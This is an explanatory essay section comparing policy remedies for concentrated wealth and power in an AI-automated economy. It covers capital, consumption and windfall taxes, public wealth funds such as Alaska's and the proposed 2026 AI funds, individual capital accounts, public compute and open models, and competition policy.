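Governments limit taxes on high incomes partly because people might work less or start fewer companies. Trammell and Patel point out that this reason would disappear if machines did all the work. They want a tax on capital that rises with the size of the fortune, heavy taxes on large inheritances, and subsidies for small ones, perhaps beginning with a payment to every baby. They expect inheritance taxes to discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

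The French economist Gabriel Zucman has a more modest plan, according to a University of Technology Sydney review of his book. He wants people with more than $100 million to pay at least 2 per cent of their wealth in tax each year. Billionaires' fortunes grow by about 6 per cent a year on average, so most would keep growing despite the tax, but it would limit how far the fastest-growing ones pulled ahead. After 50 years, a fortune growing at 9 per cent a year would be four times as large as one growing at 6 per cent. If the tax cut the faster growth rate to 7 per cent, the larger fortune would be 1.6 times the size of the other.

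Albrecht objects that workers would bear much of the cost of a capital tax. If savers will invest only when they keep a certain return after tax, they will invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to make up for the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. The easier it is for capital to replace labour, the more the capital stock has to shrink to raise the return before tax by that amount.

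The production formula used earlier for wages gives a rough estimate of the effect. If savers require a 12 per cent return after tax and the government takes 20 per cent of income from capital, capital has to earn 15 per cent before tax.

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in capital | Change in the wage | Change in workers' income if they receive all the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −13% | −5% | −0.4% |
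| 2 | −75% | −38% | −19% |

With an elasticity of 2, the tax leaves workers poorer even if the government gives them all the revenue. A worldwide agreement would not prevent this, because savers can still avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

The example is close to the worst case. Many people would keep saving even at a lower return, so wages would fall less. A tax on large fortunes alone would also leave smaller savers' returns untaxed, so they could replace some of the missing capital and own a larger share of the total. Albrecht's objection is strongest while most people still live on their wages. Once machines did all the work, there would be hardly any wages left to lose, though Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow the growth of the whole economy.

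Owners can also move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all her new investment into the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, she needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other country. At 100 per cent, she needs no more than a year. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might become too powerful for other countries to punish.

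Trammell and Patel think a capital tax needs international agreement, which any large country could block. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15 per cent minimum tax on large companies' profits. In January 2026 they exempted American companies from the tax's main rules after pressure from the United States.

### Taxing spending, land and extraordinary profits

A tax on spending avoids some of these problems. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Suppose one person spends 20,000 dollars a year, another spends a million, and the rate is 10 per cent. The tax raises 102,000 dollars and each person gets 51,000 back, so the poorer one gains 49,000. But if the richer one owns ten billion dollars, the tax takes only 0.001 per cent of that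 each year. Trammell and Patel expect ownership of capital to end up completely concentrated under such a tax, even if nobody is poor.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood suggest that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue once AI displaces workers. They warn that this may not last, because AI systems could eventually use most of what the economy produces for their own operation and growth, and people's spending would then be too small a share to raise enough revenue. Governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves. The right rate would depend on how patient people were, since taxing less now leaves more to tax later.

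Most countries already have a value-added tax and could raise it without other countries' agreement. They could also tax land and minerals, which owners can't move to another country. But natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income, so even a tax that took all of it would raise relatively little.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits larger than any company has ever earned. For example, a company might pledge half of its profits above 1 per cent of world output (about $1.2 trillion). If it then earned $2 trillion in a year, it would give away $400 billion, or about $50 for every person in the world. The promise costs almost nothing to make today, and the money could reach people in poor countries whose governments have no power to tax the company.

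Keeping the promise would be harder. The company could hold its profits below the threshold, its shareholders could sue, or its own government could take the money first. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything more to go to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025 and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of its shares instead.

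### What a public fund could pay

A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets on behalf of a whole population. Suppose average income in a country is 90,000 dollars, and a fund owns 10 per cent of the country's capital and divides the income from it equally among everyone. If 35 per cent of national income goes to owners of capital, each person gets 3.5 per cent of average income, or 3,150 dollars. If automation raises that share to 80 per cent, each person gets 8 per cent, or 7,200 dollars. If automation also raised average income tenfold, each person would get 72,000 dollars.

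A fund therefore pays more as wages lose value, which makes it a form of insurance against the fourth premise. But if it paid out all its income, it would not keep its tenth of all capital for long. If capital earns 10 per cent a year and other owners reinvest half of that, their capital grows by 5 per cent a year while the fund's stays the same. After 50 years the fund would own only about 1 per cent of the total. To keep its share, it would have to reinvest half its income too, and the payment at a capital share of 80 per cent would drop from 8 to 4 per cent of average income.

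Someone also has to provide the capital. American households own very roughly $180 trillion, so a tenth of that would be $18 trillion, more than half of what the country produces in a year. A government could buy the assets with taxes or borrowed money, or it could take them from their owners.

Alaska has the best-known fund that pays people directly. The fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was 3,284 dollars in 2022, close to 5 per cent of average personal income in the state, and 1,000 dollars in 2025, a little over 1 per cent. A fund that owned a tenth of all capital could pay similar amounts today.

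The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that resembled it before the payments began. They found no change in the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The economist Matthew Berman found that the dividend considerably reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural areas, though the effect weakened over time. So a modest dividend helps poor people and doesn't make them stop working, but it is too small to show how people would live without wages.

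Alaska's dividend also depends on politicians. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans can vote against politicians who cut their dividend, and many do, but the legislature decides each year how much to pay.

### The AI funds proposed in 2026

Sam Altman first suggested a public stake in AI companies to Donald Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers ideas including a public wealth fund, higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and taxes on companies' AI earnings, The Decoder reports. OpenAI calls its ideas early and exploratory.

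By July, OpenAI was discussing giving 5 per cent of its shares to the government. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* put the value at $42.6 billion and said that Altman wanted other leading developers to do the same. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the others had indicated they would. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke estimate that 5 per cent of six large companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, would be worth about $800 billion.

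The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would go much further, taking half the shares of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. Quartz (2026) reports that it would apply to firms with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. According to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The table applies the same rate to all three plans.

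| Plan | Value of the shares | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 5 per cent of six large companies | $800 billion | $117 |
| 50 per cent of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $1,023 |

Even the largest payment would not replace a wage. Paying it in cash would also be hard at first. Young AI companies pay no dividends, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, so the fund would have to sell some of its shares each year or borrow. Hill and Menke describe Altman's version as a fund that the government would gradually use up, and they prefer a permanent one like Norway's. According to other reports, Altman's model is Alaska's fund, which is permanent, so he may not have decided which kind he wants.

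The plans differ most in who would control the companies. Sanders's fund would have voting shares, and a seven-member commission would use them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This could stop a company's leaders from misusing their strongest AI. But it would also give one commission half the votes in every leading American developer, and a president who managed to fill it with loyalists would gain exclusive access that could help stage a coup. Shares without votes would bring in the same income and avoid this danger.

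Owning shares could also make a government a worse regulator. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that the government would have a reason to make sure the companies never failed. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) notes that even a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give officials a financial interest in whether they restrict a new model. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation. However, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their benefits for civic life.

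Countries without large AI companies have fewer shares to take. In November the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he agreed in principle with Sanders's idea and had asked two ministries to study a fund, according to Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026). He hasn't said where the money would come from. Malaysia already makes foreign investors contribute in other ways. Google, for example, has to put about $146 million into water infrastructure as part of a $15 billion investment. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes that Britain charge AI companies for scarce things such as grid connections and public data to finance a national fund. A country can do this without owning a leading developer, but if it charges too much, the company may build its data centre elsewhere.

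### Giving people capital of their own

A government can also give people capital directly. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, prefer this to a basic income, which they say redistributes income after it has been earned and leaves ownership as unequal as before. They want everyone to have an investment account, and cite Australia's compulsory retirement savings, which have grown larger than the country's yearly output. But Australian employers pay in a percentage of each worker's wages, so contributions would stop for people who lost their jobs to AI. Berggruen and Gardels recognise that a fund for an automated economy can't depend on people having jobs.

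One alternative is to tax companies on the revenue they earn from people's data. A consultancy estimated from 2021 figures that a 1 per cent tax in California would have raised $434 million a year. That is about $11 per Californian. The tax would raise much more now, and the rate could be higher too, but companies might leave a state that acted alone.

The United States has begun to share ownership on a small scale through Trump Accounts, which give 1,000 dollars to every citizen born between 2025 and 2028, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* (2026). If that money earned 7 per cent a year, it would grow to about 3,400 dollars by the time the child was 18. Families can add up to 5,000 dollars a year, so children whose parents have money to spare will end up with much more.

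Britain's Child Trust Fund also favoured families who could afford to add money. Its 6.3 million accounts were worth £9 billion by 2023, of which the government had contributed £2 billion. The government stopped opening new accounts in 2011 to save money, but children who already had one kept it. Politicians find it harder to take back property than to cancel a payment, which is a considerable advantage if voters may lose influence later.

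The disadvantage is that people can sell what they own. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many poor people quickly sold theirs for cash to buyers who went on to control large firms. In an economy without wages, someone who sold her shares might never earn enough to replace them. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people could spend their capital. They also suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year so that their fortunes couldn't outgrow everyone else's.

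### Universal basic compute and public AI

Other proposals would share access to AI. They address the second premise, that buyers who pay more get more or better machine intelligence. In 2024 Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate.

The value of each person's allocation of tokens or compute would depend on how a government or company defined it. A fixed number of tokens loses value as prices fall. If everyone could sell 100 million tokens a year at 10 dollars per million, they would each receive 1,000 dollars, but only 100 dollars if the price fell by 90 per cent. A fixed share of all compute would hold its value better, because it would produce more tokens as chips improved, but it would still be a small income today. If Anthropic gave away a tenth of everything it sold in mid-2026, divided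 equally among Americans, each would receive tokens worth about 13 dollars a year.

Free access to AI is most useful to people who have something to combine it with, and it can't replace income or ownership for people who have neither. A tailor with a shop could use it to find customers and manage her accounts. Someone with no savings could use it to claim a benefit or answer a landlord's lawyer, but if machines did all the work, she couldn't make a living from it. Everyone else could offer the same AI services, so competition would push the price down to the cost of the compute. Profits would go to the people who owned the land, energy and factories that the AI needed.

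A government could provide access by running its own AI. Two Swiss universities and a national computing centre released an open model called Apertus in 2025, though it was well behind the frontier. Competing at the frontier would probably cost far more, since Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $9 billion in six months. A cheaper method is to run other developers' open-weight models on public computers.

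California considered something similar in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. The governor vetoed it. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI lobbied for the veto, though it now calls for broad access to AI. The company may have objected mainly to a single state regulating the industry. California's 2025 transparency law revived the proposal, but provided only for a group of experts to design the cluster.

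Public AI would protect people from a company that raised its prices or cut them off. But officials could see what people asked it, unless the law prevented them. People who needed help against the government would have good reason to use a different supplier.

### Equal terms, open models and competition

Electricity companies in many places have to serve everyone in their area who pays the regulated price. A similar duty for AI companies would stop them from favouring their own products or dropping customers without a good reason. They would still need to refuse some requests, such as for help making a dangerous pathogen, so a regulator would have to decide which refusals were fair.

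Setting a fair price would be difficult too, because electricity stays the same for decades while AI models change every few months. Equal terms might even hurt poorer customers. In the earlier example of a bank and a student, a seller that could offer only the strong model would earn as much from the bank alone as from both customers, so the student might get nothing. Even on equal terms, the bank could still buy a thousand times as much as the student.

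Open-weight models make access more equal without a regulator, though they carry the danger of misuse already described. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that language models resemble public goods because many people can use one at once, although companies can still keep people out. It scores five models for openness, capacity and effects on society. The open-weight Llama ranks first, with 0.767 out of 1, and ChatGPT last, with 0.383. These scores depend heavily on the paper's own choices, such as weighting each quality equally. The comparison with public goods also fits a model's parameters better than its use, since every answer takes up chips that nobody else can use at that moment. The paper suggests offering public computing power to developers that keep their models open, which would give companies some reason to keep releasing them.

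Competition authorities could try to keep several suppliers in business. They can block mergers and exclusive deals, or stop a cloud company from charging rival developers more than it charges itself. So far they have been cautious. Britain's authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation.

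More competition would lower prices and leave sellers with less profit and influence. It would do little for workers whom cheap models replace, and they might lose their jobs sooner. Competition law can also hinder safety, because an agreement among rivals to delay their models may count as an illegal cartel. Governments could exempt agreements that they supervise.

### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically important than compensate them for losing that importance. Theirs is the only proposal aimed mainly at the fourth premise. They want developers to build AI that helps people do more, and later to give everyone AI that is loyal to its user. They would also protect society against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to centralise control, and strengthen democratic institutions before the pressure on them grows.

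But employers decide which AI to buy. In Drago and Laine's example of the junior employee, the system costs at least $40,000 a year less than she does, so the employer has a reason to keep her only if she adds at least that much value beyond what the system does alone. Better tools might help her do that for a while, but the system would also keep improving. A government could subsidise her job or tax the system, but firms in countries that did neither would then have lower costs.

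Trammell and Patel think trying to keep labour necessary for ever is hopeless. They point out that when work stopped keeping people fit, the answer was to go to the gym, not to return to manual labour, and they think people will similarly have to find new ways to keep power widely shared. They are probably right about the long run if machines can eventually do everything. But keeping labour necessary for another ten or twenty years could still be valuable, since people would keep their wages and their ability to strike while they bargained for a share of the capital.

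### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Wealth | Political power | Control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and inheritance taxes | Reduce the largest fortunes, but may lower wages | Leave the rich with less to spend on influence | Little change |
| Consumption tax with equal payments | Raises low incomes, but large fortunes keep growing | People depend on the government to keep paying | Little change |
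| Windfall Clause | Shares extreme profits, possibly worldwide | The company may choose who benefits | Little change |
| Public wealth fund | Gives everyone income from capital | People depend on whoever sets the payments | Moves to the government if the fund votes |
| Individual capital accounts | Spread ownership if people don't sell | Harder for a government to take back | Little change, since small owners have few votes |
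| Free compute and public AI | Help little without other assets | Help people deal with officials and courts | Add a supplier, though perhaps a government one |
| Duty to serve all customers | Little change | Protects people from being cut off | Gives a regulator some of the companies' power |
| Open-weight models and competition law | Lower prices and sellers' profits | Weaken the largest companies | Spread it more widely |
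| AI that keeps people useful | Preserves wages for a time | Preserves the power to strike | Little change unless people control their own AI |

The remedies that do most to spread wealth need a strong government to collect the money, and some would make that government stronger. Those that spread control over AI mostly leave the distribution of wealth unchanged. A country could combine the two kinds, for example by taxing large fortunes to fund individual accounts while keeping several independent AI developers in business. The owners of those fortunes and the leaders of those companies would have the most reason to oppose this combination, and could do so more easily once the government no longer needed anyone else's work.
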